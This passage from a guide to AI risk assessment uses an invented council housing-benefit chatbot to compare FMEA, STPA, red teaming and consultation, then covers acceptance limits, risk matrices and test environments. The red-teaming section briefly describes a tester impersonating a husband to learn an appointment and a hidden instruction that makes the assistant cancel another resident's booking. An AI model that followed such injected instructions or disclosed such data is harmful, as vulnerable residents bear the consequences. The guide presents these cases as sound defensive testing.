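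| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of functions or process steps | Ways each step can fail, with causes and effects | Harm that arises although every step works |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A map of who controls what and what they learn in return | Unsafe actions and the situations that lead to them | Whatever the map leaves out |
| Adversarial probing | A running system and people trying to make it fail | Examples of harmful outputs | Harm from ordinary questions |
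| Consulting people affected | The experience of users, staff and others | Accounts of how the system could hurt them | People who did not take part, and hidden technical faults |

### Question lists and past incidents

The easiest way to start is with a list of questions. The UK government's toolkit sorts its questions into nine categories, from financial risks to risks to people and the environment. They include how the team will protect vulnerable users and whether people who feel wronged by an output can seek redress. The guidance calls for a team that includes lawyers, security staff, experts on the service and end users. It describes its list as only a starting point.

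Many of the questions concern the organisation, such as whether someone is responsible for the data or has had the right training. A team can answer all of these satisfactorily without learning anything about how the assistant might harm residents. The toolkit also defines a risk as a future event that affects the organisation's objectives. Under this definition, an eligible resident never applying might not count as a risk, because it saves the council work and may not affect any of its written objectives. The council should therefore consider what the answer to each question means for residents as well as for itself.

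Incident records include cases that people listing hazards may not have considered. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, held 869 incidents in January 2025. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares these incidents with 967 risks described by researchers and with the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany published AI models. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up 22 per cent of the incidents and 17 per cent of the risks researchers described, but only 4 per cent of those developers mentioned.

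The comparison supports looking beyond what a developer has written. Only 14 per cent of the 461,181 model cards had a section on risk, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact duplicates. The comparison is weaker evidence of how common each harm is. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18 per cent of the researchers' risks and 4 per cent of the incidents. But newspapers can report a fraud on the day it comes to light, whereas they have no event to report when people gradually stop claiming a benefit. Rao and colleagues say that slow, systemic harms are less likely to reach the news.

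The assessor also has to judge whether a failure seen in another system could happen in the new one. Suppose a bank's chatbot misstated a fee. The council's assistant could misstate a rule in the same way, and the consequences would be worse. The bank's customer will see the fee on the next statement, but a resident who doesn't apply for benefit because of the error receives nothing that would reveal it.

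*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool built to help with this judgement. It ranks 2,034 recorded incidents by their relevance to a new product, using the similarity between the incident and product descriptions and eight features such as the field of use and the type of user. A language model, with people checking a sample of its judgements, preferred the tool's recommendations to a generic alternative in 86.2 per cent of comparisons. A language model had also produced the relevance scores used to train the tool, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the recommended incidents would happen again. The 21 people who tried the tool pointed out features it had ignored, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, so Tang and colleagues added 13 features.

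### Failure modes and effects analysis

In an FMEA, the team lists everything a system or process has to do and asks how each item could go wrong. Engineers have used the method on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out its steps, which for the assistant's booking function might give this:

1. **Function:** book an appointment.
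2. **Failure mode:** the assistant confirms a booking that does not exist.
3. **Effect:** the resident travels to the office, finds no officer free and starts the claim late.
4. **Cause:** the booking system did not respond in time, and the assistant treated the silence as success.
5. **Detection:** staff could compare the confirmations in the chat log with the calendar.

The team also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to rank the failures and recommends an action for each one.

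The method suits the booking function because everyone agrees on what a correct booking is. It works less well on a function such as "explain the rules", where an answer can be true and polite but still mislead the reader. The team will leave misleading answers off the list if it does not think of them as failures.

### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from what people stand to lose and works back to the actions that could cause the loss. Unlike older techniques, it looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applied STPA to a medical robot.

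For example, the council might change a benefit deadline at 9 a.m., while the assistant's copy of the rules updates at midnight. A resident who asks at noon gets the wrong deadline, even though the web page is right, the assistant quotes its copy accurately, and the update runs on schedule.

The analysis has four steps:

1. **Name the losses.** For the council, these include an eligible resident going without benefit. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, points out that a loss in STPA can be anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including a loss of fairness. A team can therefore start from a value in its ethical guidelines and look for actions that would violate it.
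2. **Map the control structure.** Managers set the assistant's instructions, the assistant advises residents, and residents decide whether to apply. The map also shows the feedback that each of them receives, such as complaints and application figures.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The team takes each action and asks when it would be unsafe.
4. **Work out the scenarios.** For each unsafe action, the team asks what could lead to it.

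In the third step, the team might examine the action "tell a resident that they do not qualify". This is unsafe if the resident does qualify, if it comes before the assistant has asked about the resident's circumstances, or if the answer leaves out an exception. Failing to tell a resident who doesn't qualify causes a smaller harm, a wasted application.

The map also shows why the council has no record of the residents whom the assistant deters from applying. They submit no application, so they never receive a refusal that they could appeal.

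The main drawback of STPA is the amount of material it produces. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially, since each loss is linked to several hazards and each hazard to several unsafe actions. A small team can limit the work by analysing only the functions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### The dispute over methods built for hardware

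Khlaaf objected to using FMEA on AI systems. FMEA suits hardware, where parts fail at random through wear or radiation, at rates engineers have measured. Software fails systematically, because a design fault causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, until someone changes the design. She argued that treating such failures as random gives meaningless rates and draws attention away from the design fault. Machine learning makes this problem worse, because developers design how a model learns but do not directly determine what it learns.

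The council's assistant illustrates the difference. If it overlooks an exception for people who receive a certain pension, its errors will repeatedly affect those people rather than residents at random, and its overall error rate will depend on how many of them write in.

She also complained that FMEA examines components, so it misses harm that emerges from the whole system. She still accepted it for hardware components within a wider assessment and recommended STPA for the interactions.

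Those who favour using both methods argue mainly from experience. In 2022 Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the ethical risks of machine learning, and reported that FMEA and STPA could give that work a useful structure. However, the interviewees were giving first impressions, and they expected either method to be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, based on eight interviews, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

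Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) gave a stronger reply after Khlaaf's paper. In *Beyond the ML Model*, they applied both methods, unmodified, to a system that generates images from text. They gathered information from 15 artists and 8 people who had developed or evaluated such systems, then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other models, and an artist's use of the product. Each method took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours per stage. Both methods found social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, even though the team had little information about the model itself.

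This largely answers the complaint about components, because an analyst can apply FMEA to the steps of a process, including what a user does with the output. The complaint about rates remains, since a likelihood score is still a guess when nobody has measured how often the failure occurs. Rismani and colleagues also called their analysis illustrative and incomplete, and had no independent list of hazards to show what each method had missed. The council can reasonably use FMEA to prompt its thinking but should not treat the scores as measurements.

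### Adversarial probing and consulting the people affected

In adversarial probing, often called red teaming, people or programs try to make the system behave badly. A tester might pose as a resident's husband to find out when her appointment is, or hide an instruction in a message to make the assistant cancel someone else's appointment. From each successful attempt, the team learns of a hazard and the words that triggered it.

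The term "red teaming" comes from cybersecurity. Khlaaf pointed out that a red team in that field stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Probing a language model for harmful outputs is closer to stress testing. It can show that a failure is possible, but if a council's testers find no failure, the council still can't rule one out.

Testers also tend to find what they set out to find. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, describes how lists of risks and assumed attackers guide which harms testers look for and which groups of users they consider. The resident who loses most from the housing assistant may ask an ordinary question that no attacker would think of.

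People affected by the system can fill some of these gaps. A benefits officer knows which rules residents misunderstand, and a debt adviser has met people who were wrongly turned away. Users may also have different priorities from developers. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of problems users reported with major chatbots, the most frequent complaint was poor performance. Wrong answers are the council's central concern, though they may seem mundane to a specialist in AI ethics.

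The two methods can be combined. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers asked people from stereotyped groups to probe a language model for stereotypes about their own group. Most were surprised at how readily the model produced them. The exercise also turned stereotyping from an abstract concern into a personal threat for participants, so organisations that run such exercises should warn volunteers and let them stop.

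Consultation fails when it does not reach the people the system could harm. An online survey about the assistant will not reach residents without internet access, and residents cannot report losing a benefit they never knew they could claim. Advisers who see these residents for other reasons may be the best people available to consult in their place.

### Whether AI helps people list hazards

Teams have begun asking language models to list hazards. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested this in ten workshops with 54 participants, some of whom had AI help. Other experts then rated the results.

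| System under discussion | Risks listed with AI help | Risks listed without |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 96 | 80 |
| Kidney allocation | 46 | 42 |

For the chatbot, the experts rated the risks that AI-assisted teams identified as more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. For kidney allocation, a specialised medical task, AI assistance brought little improvement. The risks people identified themselves were more often systemic and long-term, while the AI's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. Some participants said they became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

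Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used AI before the meeting instead. They had a language model play stakeholders such as parents, pharmacists and policy makers, who passed risks to one another. Eleven teams, with 40 people in total, then discussed a companion chatbot. Six teams started from the AI's list, and five from a list of the same length by human practitioners. The teams with the AI's list identified 21.1 further risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from the later effects of those consequences.

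The study covered one product and compared teams on the number and type of risks, so some of the extra risks may be far-fetched. It also gives a reason not to rely on the AI's list alone. Of the 244 risks that 45 practitioners had suggested, only 108 (44 per cent) matched a risk generated by the AI systems that Zhou and colleagues tested. They warned organisations not to present simulated stakeholders to auditors or regulators as evidence of what real people think.

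Neither study checked whether the risks later occurred. The two studies are also not independent, because Quercia worked on both, and Zhou and colleagues took their practitioners' risks from the other group's workshops.

An AI tool for hazard analysis can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA of such tools, which found that a call to the model might go unrecorded, that parts of the same analysis might come from different versions of the model, and that somebody could tamper with the system's description to steer the results. The council should record the prompts and the model version. It should also let people write their own list of hazards first, as many participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred, and then ask the AI what they have missed.

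### The hazards of the housing assistant

Applied to the council's description, these methods might produce six hazards, which the team would enter in its risk register and then score:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Where the team might find it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells an eligible resident that they do not qualify | The resident never applies and falls behind with the rent | STPA, or a debt adviser |
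| It gives an old deadline after a rule has changed | The claim arrives late and the resident loses money | STPA |
| It confirms an appointment that is not in the calendar | The resident makes a wasted journey and claims late | FMEA |
| It reveals a resident's appointment to someone else | A violent former partner learns where the resident will be | Adversarial probing |
| It answers less accurately when a resident writes in halting English | Those residents lose money more often than others | Question list on fairness, or residents themselves |
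| It gives a routine answer to someone facing eviction within days | The resident loses their home before an officer hears of it | Benefits officers |

The broad label "inaccuracy" would cover at least four of these hazards, but the team could not test or reduce them as a single problem, because their causes and the people they affect differ.

### From a true sentence to a lost benefit

The first hazard in the table can arise without any obvious malfunction. Suppose the rules set a limit on savings but exempt people who receive a certain pension.

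1. A retired resident with savings above the limit asks, "Can I get help with my rent if I have savings?" She receives the pension but does not mention it, because she has no idea that it matters.
2. The assistant searches the council's pages and finds the one about the limit. The exemption is on another page.
3. It replies that people with savings above the limit do not qualify, without asking about her pension.
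4. She believes it, since the answer is on the council's own website, and closes the chat.
5. She does not apply. The council therefore sends no refusal, and she has no decision to appeal against.
6. She pays the full rent from her savings, cuts back on heating and eventually falls into arrears.

The hazard is the answer in the third step, and the harm begins in the fifth, when she goes without money she is entitled to. The search found a relevant page, and the answer summarized it accurately. An FMEA would reveal the problem only if the team had listed "ask about exemptions" among the assistant's functions. An STPA would give the team a better chance of finding the problem, because the team would have to ask whether the assistant could tell someone that they do not qualify before it had enough information.

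Other causes could lead to the same answer. The assistant's copy of the rules might be out of date, or a new version of the model might not ask follow-up questions that the old one did. The team should record each cause separately, because combining the two web pages would fix only one of them.

The conversation would look like a success because the council's logs would show one short question, a prompt answer and no complaint. If one conversation in a thousand went this way, there would be 40 a month, many of them with people who have the same pension. The council would find them only by checking for them, for example by asking the assistant questions its officers can already answer.

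## Turning principles into limits on acceptable risk

The council in the invented example now has a list of six hazards, but the list does not show how much of each one to accept. Suppose testers find that the assistant gives one wrong refusal, telling an eligible resident that they do not qualify, in every 2,000 conversations. Managers may disagree sharply about whether that makes the assistant reliable, so the council has to turn "reliable" into an acceptance criterion before the results arrive.

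### From a value to a limit

*capAI*, a March 2022 procedure for checking systems against the EU's proposed AI Act, aims to turn broad ethical principles into criteria that an assessor can verify. According to its introduction, when principles are vague, organisations mix and match them to justify what they already do, a habit known as "ethics shopping".

Reliability converts fairly well:

| Stage | The council's entry |
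|---|---|
| Value | The assistant should be reliable |
| Requirement | It must not tell a resident who qualifies for housing benefit that they do not |
| Measure | The share of conversations in which a benefits officer, checking against the full rules, finds a wrong refusal |
| Acceptance criterion | No more than 0.1 per cent of conversations, or 1 in 1,000 |

Each row involves choosing what a principle means. Reliability could also mean staying online or confirming only real appointments, so the team writes a separate requirement for each.

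The measure depends on what officers count as wrong. The retired resident with savings received an accurate summary of a web page that left out the exemption for people with her pension. Officers would mark the answer correct if they checked it against that page, but wrong if they checked it against the full rules. Two officers should mark the same sample separately, and the team should rewrite the marking instructions wherever the two disagree.

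The council must also decide which mistakes matter more. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this is a value judgement that varies between fields. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, and criminal courts about convicting an innocent person. For the council, a wrong refusal is worse than wrongly encouraging someone to apply, which wastes an evening of form-filling and some officer time.

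If the council limits only wrong refusals, though, the supplier can meet the limit by making the assistant tell everybody to apply, which would make the advice useless. The council therefore needs a second, looser limit on wrong encouragement.

### Why dignity is harder to convert

Many guidelines also include respect for human dignity. One legal reading of dignity is the "object formula", which forbids treating a person as a mere object for someone else's ends. Orwat and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet developed the concept far enough to provide criteria for risk assessment.

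The council might require that a resident can reach an officer who will consider their circumstances and explain the answer. It could measure what share of residents who ask for an officer speak to one within a working day, and set a minimum of 95 per cent.

That would be a sensible rule, but it measures only waiting times. If an officer rang back within the hour and treated the resident with contempt, the call would still count as a success. Someone too embarrassed to ask for help would not appear in the figures. Scoring the politeness of the assistant's messages would be no better, since the assistant can be courteous and still put a person in the wrong category without asking about their life.

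Reliability can be measured more directly than dignity. If the assistant gave no wrong refusals, that particular harm would have stopped, but the council could call every resident back within a day and still not know whether it was treating them with dignity.

A poor measure can also change what people take the value to mean. Orwat and colleagues give the example of privacy metrics such as k-anonymity, which checks that each person's record looks the same as those of several others. Such metrics treat privacy as anonymity or secrecy, but the legal right also protects people's freedom to develop their own identity. Similarly, managers who see a callback figure every month may come to believe that respecting dignity just means having enough staff to make the calls.

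The researchers recommend defining in advance the conditions under which automated decisions should not happen. They suggest including cases where the organisation cannot explain the decision to the person affected, and decisions about goods essential for a decent life. Help with rent is surely one of those goods. The council's description of the assistant's purpose already excludes deciding claims. Under this approach, that exclusion would be a fixed condition, so the council could not drop it later on the grounds that accuracy had improved.

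Some matters would still need judgement. A small panel of residents and debt advisers could read a sample of conversations and write down what they found demeaning. Another panel might disagree, so this would be weaker evidence than a rate, but the council would learn what people objected to.

### Who should choose the limits

The draft European standard prEN 18228 lets providers set the acceptable levels of risk, as long as their criteria are objective. CEN and CENELEC give the criteria their own clause, with one process for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

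The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something. Such data can show that 40 residents a month would be wrongly refused, but not that this number is acceptable. A provider can only state its limit precisely, give evidence for the facts behind it, and explain the remaining judgement.

Providers are also poorly placed to make that judgement alone. The supplier in the example loses sales if its limit is too strict, and it does not know how many of the council's residents would fall into arrears after a wrong refusal. The UK government asks the organisation that will use the system to set the limit. Senior leaders decide the organisation's appetite for AI risk, ideally in line with its appetite for other risks, and the departmental board approves it. These people know the service better, but they are also responsible for its budget.

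Several scholars want more people involved in deciding which risks are acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU relied on a simplistic idea of trust when it equated trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), they recommend a more participatory approach when public bodies use AI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, want judgements of acceptability to have civic legitimacy, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. Orwat and colleagues would settle the most basic choices through democratic processes.

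These arguments are about who has the right to decide. They do not show that participation produces better limits, and it could produce worse ones, for example if most residents accepted errors that fell on a few pensioners. The arguments are still persuasive for a council, because its residents cannot claim housing benefit from anyone else.

The project team could estimate the risk, residents and debt advisers could comment on it, and elected councillors could vote on the limit in public. Councillors should see the figure as "40 wrong refusals a month" as well as "0.1 per cent", because the percentage alone makes the harm easy to overlook.

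### Scoring a hazard with the UK toolkit

Before it sets limits, the team needs some way to compare its six hazards. The UK government's toolkit gives each risk a likelihood from 1 to 5 and an impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies them. The bands for likelihood, and for one of the many kinds of impact, are:

| Score | Likelihood | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 per cent | Under £1,000 |
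| 2 | 5 to 20 per cent | £1,000 to £5,000 |
| 3 | 20 to 50 per cent | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4 | 50 to 80 per cent | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80 per cent | Over £100,000 |

Suppose a wrong refusal costs a resident £3,000 in lost benefit. That loss scores 2 for one resident, but if 40 residents each lose £3,000, the total of £120,000 scores 5. The toolkit does not specify whether to score the individual loss or the total. In another row, for equity and fairness, a "significant negative impact" scores 4.

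Teams may weight the outcomes or use the highest score. The council counts the cost for one resident, judges the effect on fairness to be significant, and takes the higher figure, 4. It leaves out the row on delays, under which any wait of more than 24 hours for a service is "catastrophic". That row may suit an emergency line, but it would put almost every fault in a benefits office at the top of the scale.

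The team then compares the result with the organisation's risk appetite. The toolkit describes five increasing levels of appetite ("averse", "minimal", "cautious", "open" and "eager") for categories such as fairness, security and legal compliance. On fairness, a cautious organisation accepts projects with "little chance" of significant harm to rights or unfair discrimination, provided the benefits outweigh the risk and the team takes steps to reduce it.

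The guidance calls for measurable levels of appetite, but these descriptions contain no scores. One board could decide that a score of 8 fits "cautious", and another could allow 12. For risks to people and the environment, the averse level rules out projects with a "high chance" of repercussions, while the minimal level, which is meant to be more tolerant, accepts only a "low chance". If this wording is read literally, the averse organisation could take the bigger risk. The government tells organisations to adapt these examples, and the council would have to do so.

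### One hazard, two scores

The team estimates that wrong refusals will occur in 0.1 per cent of conversations. The likelihood score depends on what it counts:

| What the team counts | Probability | Likelihood | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong refusal in a given conversation | 0.1 per cent | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| At least one wrong refusal in a given month | Almost 100 per cent | 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

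If each conversation has a probability *p* of a wrong refusal, the chance of at least one in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 40,000, that chance is far above 99.99 per cent.

The toolkit's likelihood scale has no unit or time period. A team that wants to launch can therefore report a score of 4, while a team that wants more money for testing can report 20, and both scores would be consistent with the toolkit and free of arithmetic errors.

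Neither score is much use for tracking the hazard either. If likelihood is measured per conversation, it stays at 1 until wrong refusals reach 5 per cent, so the assistant could turn away 1,999 eligible residents a month and still score 4. If it is measured per month, the score stays at 20 even if the supplier cuts wrong refusals from 40 to 2, because the chance of at least one is still about 86 per cent.

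The team should therefore state the unit, the period and the denominator before it scores anything. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, requires this for every rate and every loss. The denominator can matter as much as the period. If only 4,000 of the council's 40,000 conversations come from eligible residents asking whether they qualify, the same 40 wrong refusals are 0.1 per cent of all conversations but 1 per cent of those where this mistake can happen.

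Car makers have the same difficulty. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes a standard hazard analysis in which engineers may define exposure as either how often a situation arises or the share of driving time it takes up. Switching definitions can change the score entirely. In a borderline case, dropping from the strictest safety level to the one below can halve the development effort, which gives car makers a financial incentive to choose the definition that produces the lower level.

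### The case against risk matrices, and the defence

Many organisations plot such scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

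Krisper lists 24 problems, several of which come from the scales. The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they show which category is higher but not by how much, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. On the toolkit's scales, for example, a risk with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2 scores 10, while one with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 scores 8. The matrix therefore ranks the first risk higher, but using the middle of each band, its expected cost is £2,700 (90 per cent of £3,000), compared with £7,500 (12.5 per cent of £60,000) for the second.

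Frequent small losses are especially easy to underrate. In an example Krisper takes from earlier critics, one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, although the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Wrong refusals are like the small spills, because each one affects only one household and no single month looks like a crisis.

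The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes "accident splitting", which means recording one safety issue as several, each with a lower apparent risk. A hazard with a 60 per cent chance of occurring scores 4 for likelihood on the UK toolkit's scale. If a team splits it into five independent causes, each with a chance of about 17 per cent, each cause scores only 2. The council should still record the causes separately, but score the hazard as a whole.

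The same guidance warns that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, choose estimates that keep a risk below the level that senior managers would review. A matrix also rates each risk separately, so it doesn't show the system's total risk.

Readers can misunderstand even a sound matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, using imaginary flood risks. The matrices were not always better than a plain paragraph of text. People understood them better when the labels rose as steeply as the quantities they stood for, as with labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. In the toolkit, each step up in cost to citizens is a four- or fivefold increase, but the score rises by only one. The experiments measured how well the public understood the matrices and did not test whether organisations using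 matrices had fewer accidents.

Defenders of risk matrices mostly have a different use in mind. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues from practice that they prompt discussion, make priorities more consistent and direct attention to the highest risks, and that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. He replies to critics that their studies examine a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs, which is not how people use one. *Developing and Using Risk Matrices*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, also attributes much of the confusion to people building and using matrices incorrectly.

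Better definitions would fix the missing unit in the council's case but not the multiplication, which goes wrong even when everyone follows the instructions. The argument for matrices is convincing for running a meeting and for a first sorting of hazards, and the Ministry of Defence recommends them for such an early, coarse sift. It advises against using them to check whether a system meets a quantitative target, which is what an acceptance criterion is for.

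Proposals to replace the matrix take opposite approaches. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) starts from likelihood times impact, adds adjustments for regulation, technical exposure and setting, and then runs a simulation to produce a composite score. It draws its 29 groups of vulnerabilities from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, so the categories have some basis in experience. But the extra steps require a team to choose more numbers, and the simulation cannot correct bad guesses in its inputs.

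Krisper would estimate real quantities, with ranges to show the uncertainty. Srivastava uses a formula of this kind for losses that people can measure:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability that the failure causes harm × average severity of that harm

Suppose half of the residents who receive a wrong refusal give up, and each loses £3,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.5 × £3,000, or £1.50 per conversation, which is £60,000 a month. If the share who give up is between a quarter and three quarters, the expected monthly loss is between £30,000 and £90,000. These inputs are guesses too, but a debt adviser can challenge an estimate that half of residents give up far more easily than an impact score of 4.

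Srivastava acknowledges that his method has not been empirically validated. He does not apply its formula to harms that have no natural unit, so the method would not help the council decide how much risk to dignity is acceptable.

### Justifying forty wrong refusals a month

At 40,000 conversations a month, the council's limit of 0.1 per cent permits 40 wrong refusals a month, or 480 a year. Some possible justifications for this limit are inadequate. Residents gain nothing from its being a round number. The risk score of 4 looks low only because the team counted per conversation. The team also expected about this rate from the start, but setting the limit at the expected rate mainly ensures that the system will pass.

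A better ground is that the council has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Safety engineers use this rule for risks that are neither intolerable nor trivial. It requires an organisation to keep reducing them until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The draft AI Act instead required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino called that unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and argued for a reasonableness test. Under a literal reading of "possible", a council could never stop adding checks, because it could always pay another officer to check another answer.

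*Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, interprets the final Act's requirement of acceptable residual risk as roughly a "reasonably practicable" standard, although the Act does not use that phrase.

Under this rule, the council still has work to do once the rate is below the 0.1 per cent ceiling. Putting the savings limit and the pension exemption on the same web page would take an afternoon. If that prevented even ten wrong refusals a month, the council could not defend leaving the pages as they were, whatever the overall rate. Having an officer approve every message in all 40,000 conversations would probably be disproportionate, and residents would have to wait until morning for an answer. The rule only works if the council counts residents' losses as well as its own costs, because doing nothing would look better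 if it counted only its own costs.

Another possible reason to accept the risk is that the assistant does no worse than the present service. Suppose officers used to advise 10,000 residents a month and wrongly turned away 3 in every 1,000, or 30 people. The assistant's rate would be a third of theirs, but it handles four times as many conversations, so wrong refusals would rise to 40 a month.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what residents in the other 30,000 conversations would have done without the assistant. Some would have had no advice, and the assistant may lead many of them to benefits they would never have claimed. Others would have sent in a form, and for them a wrong refusal is a pure loss. Srivastava asks assessors to state which alternative they are using for comparison, since the difference in loss can be negative or positive.

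The council probably does not know its officers' error rate, because a resident turned away over the telephone leaves no record either. It can measure this by asking officers and the assistant the same test questions. Even equal error rates would not mean equal harm, because officers differ in the mistakes they make, and a resident who rings again may get someone who knows the exemption. The assistant applies the same faulty reasoning to everybody, which is why Orwat and colleagues warn that small errors in automated systems can affect large parts of a population. The comparison also assumes that the present service is good enough to copy.

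Both of these grounds weigh harm against cost or benefit. Orwat and colleagues object to weighing fundamental rights in this way. They regard such rights as boundaries that the state may cross only in narrowly defined circumstances, and think that placing violations on a graded scale suggests a right can be partly given up. Similarly, under Srivastava's method, no business benefit can justify an exception to a categorical prohibition, and a system may not go into full use while it remains unclear whether it breaches one.

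The objection is strongest where the council can prevent the harm by design. One of its six hazards is that the assistant reveals an appointment to a violent former partner. A limit of "no more than 0.1 per cent" would be indefensible. The council can instead require a technical restriction that stops the assistant's account from retrieving an appointment until the resident has proved who they are. Engineers can inspect that restriction directly, whereas no number of test conversations without a leak could prove that the rate is zero.

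A limit of zero on wrong refusals would be harder to defend. No human or automatic adviser avoids them completely, so the limit would forbid giving advice at all, and some residents would miss out on benefits because nobody had told them to apply. Tolerating a certain rate of these mistakes is reasonable if they fall more or less at random.

The wrong refusals may not fall at random. Suppose all 40 go to people with the exempting pension, and only 50 such people ask each month. The overall rate is still 0.1 per cent, but this group's is 80 per cent, and the council may be discriminating unlawfully against older residents. Primatech, writing about industrial plants, recommends separate criteria for individuals and for groups, so that no single person bears too large a share of the risk. The council needs a similar rule under which the assistant fails if it regularly misses any exemption, however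 few people that exemption covers.

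## Building the test environment

The council has set a limit of one wrong refusal in 1,000 conversations, and it needs a safe way to find out whether the assistant stays within that limit. A test environment is a controlled setting for running and observing a system without affecting real people or live services. Its contents determine which hazards testers can find. For example, testers who have only a list of written questions cannot detect false appointment confirmations, because they have no calendar to check them against.

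Testers mostly choose from four kinds of environment, and often combine them:

| Environment | What it can reveal | Main costs | Where it departs from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Wrong answers to known questions, and changes between versions | Writing and checking the correct answers | Each conversation ends after one answer |
| Simulated users | Mistakes that develop over several messages | Checking the simulated users and marking long conversations | Programs write and react differently from worried people |
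| Copy of the working system with synthetic records | Faults between the system and the services it connects to | Building the copy and keeping it up to date | Invented records are tidier than real ones |
| Closed setting for agents that use tools | What the system does with its permissions | Isolation, monitoring and specialist staff | Few outside services, and often nobody reacting to what the agent does |

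### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set, often called a benchmark, is a list of questions with agreed answers. The council's officers might write 600 questions about housing benefit and work out each answer from the full rules. At 15 minutes a question, that would take 150 hours, or about four weeks for one officer. The council could then reuse the questions whenever the supplier changed the model, and officers would only need to mark the new answers.

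The weakness of a test set is that the people writing the questions may include details that users leave out. An officer testing the savings exemption will probably mention both the savings and the pension, whereas the retired resident in the earlier example mentioned only her savings. Officers can add her question to the set, but the correct response is a follow-up question, and the test ends before she can reply.

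Accuracy on the 600 questions is also different from accuracy on everything residents might ask. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", and the two need different calculations, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. NIST has drafted guidance on this kind of testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Organisations often use benchmarks when they are short of time or money, but according to ExecutiveGov, NIST cautions that benchmarks do not suit every evaluation.

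Test questions also lose their value once the developer has seen them. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that NIST hides the test data for an image analysis programme from the developers whose models it evaluates. The council could do the same on a small scale by giving the supplier 200 questions for fixing problems and keeping the other 400 hidden.

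### Simulated users and recruited testers

A simulated user is a program, usually a second language model, that plays the part of a person. The council could have it play a 71-year-old tenant with savings and the exempting pension, who mentions the pension only if asked. The test conversation can then go wrong as the real one did, if the assistant never asks about the pension.

Such a program could hold 1,000 conversations overnight. At five minutes each, an officer would need 83 hours to mark them, so most of the expense comes after the run. The council could have another language model do a first sort, but officers would still have to check the conversations it flagged and a sample of those it passed.

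Simulated residents can also be too helpful. The model may mention the pension unprompted because it appears in the profile, which would hide the fault the council is looking for. When told to write in halting English, it may add spelling mistakes to otherwise well-organised sentences, whereas a real message might run three problems together and leave out the question. Before relying on the simulation, officers should compare a batch of its messages with those they receive every day.

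Recruited people are slower and more expensive, but they do things nobody scripted. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme uses them at two of its three levels of testing. NIST says that model testing confirms the capabilities a system is supposed to have, red teaming tries to make it cause harm, and field testing examines how people ordinarily use it. Przybocki, a NIST official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, said that human testers can help reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

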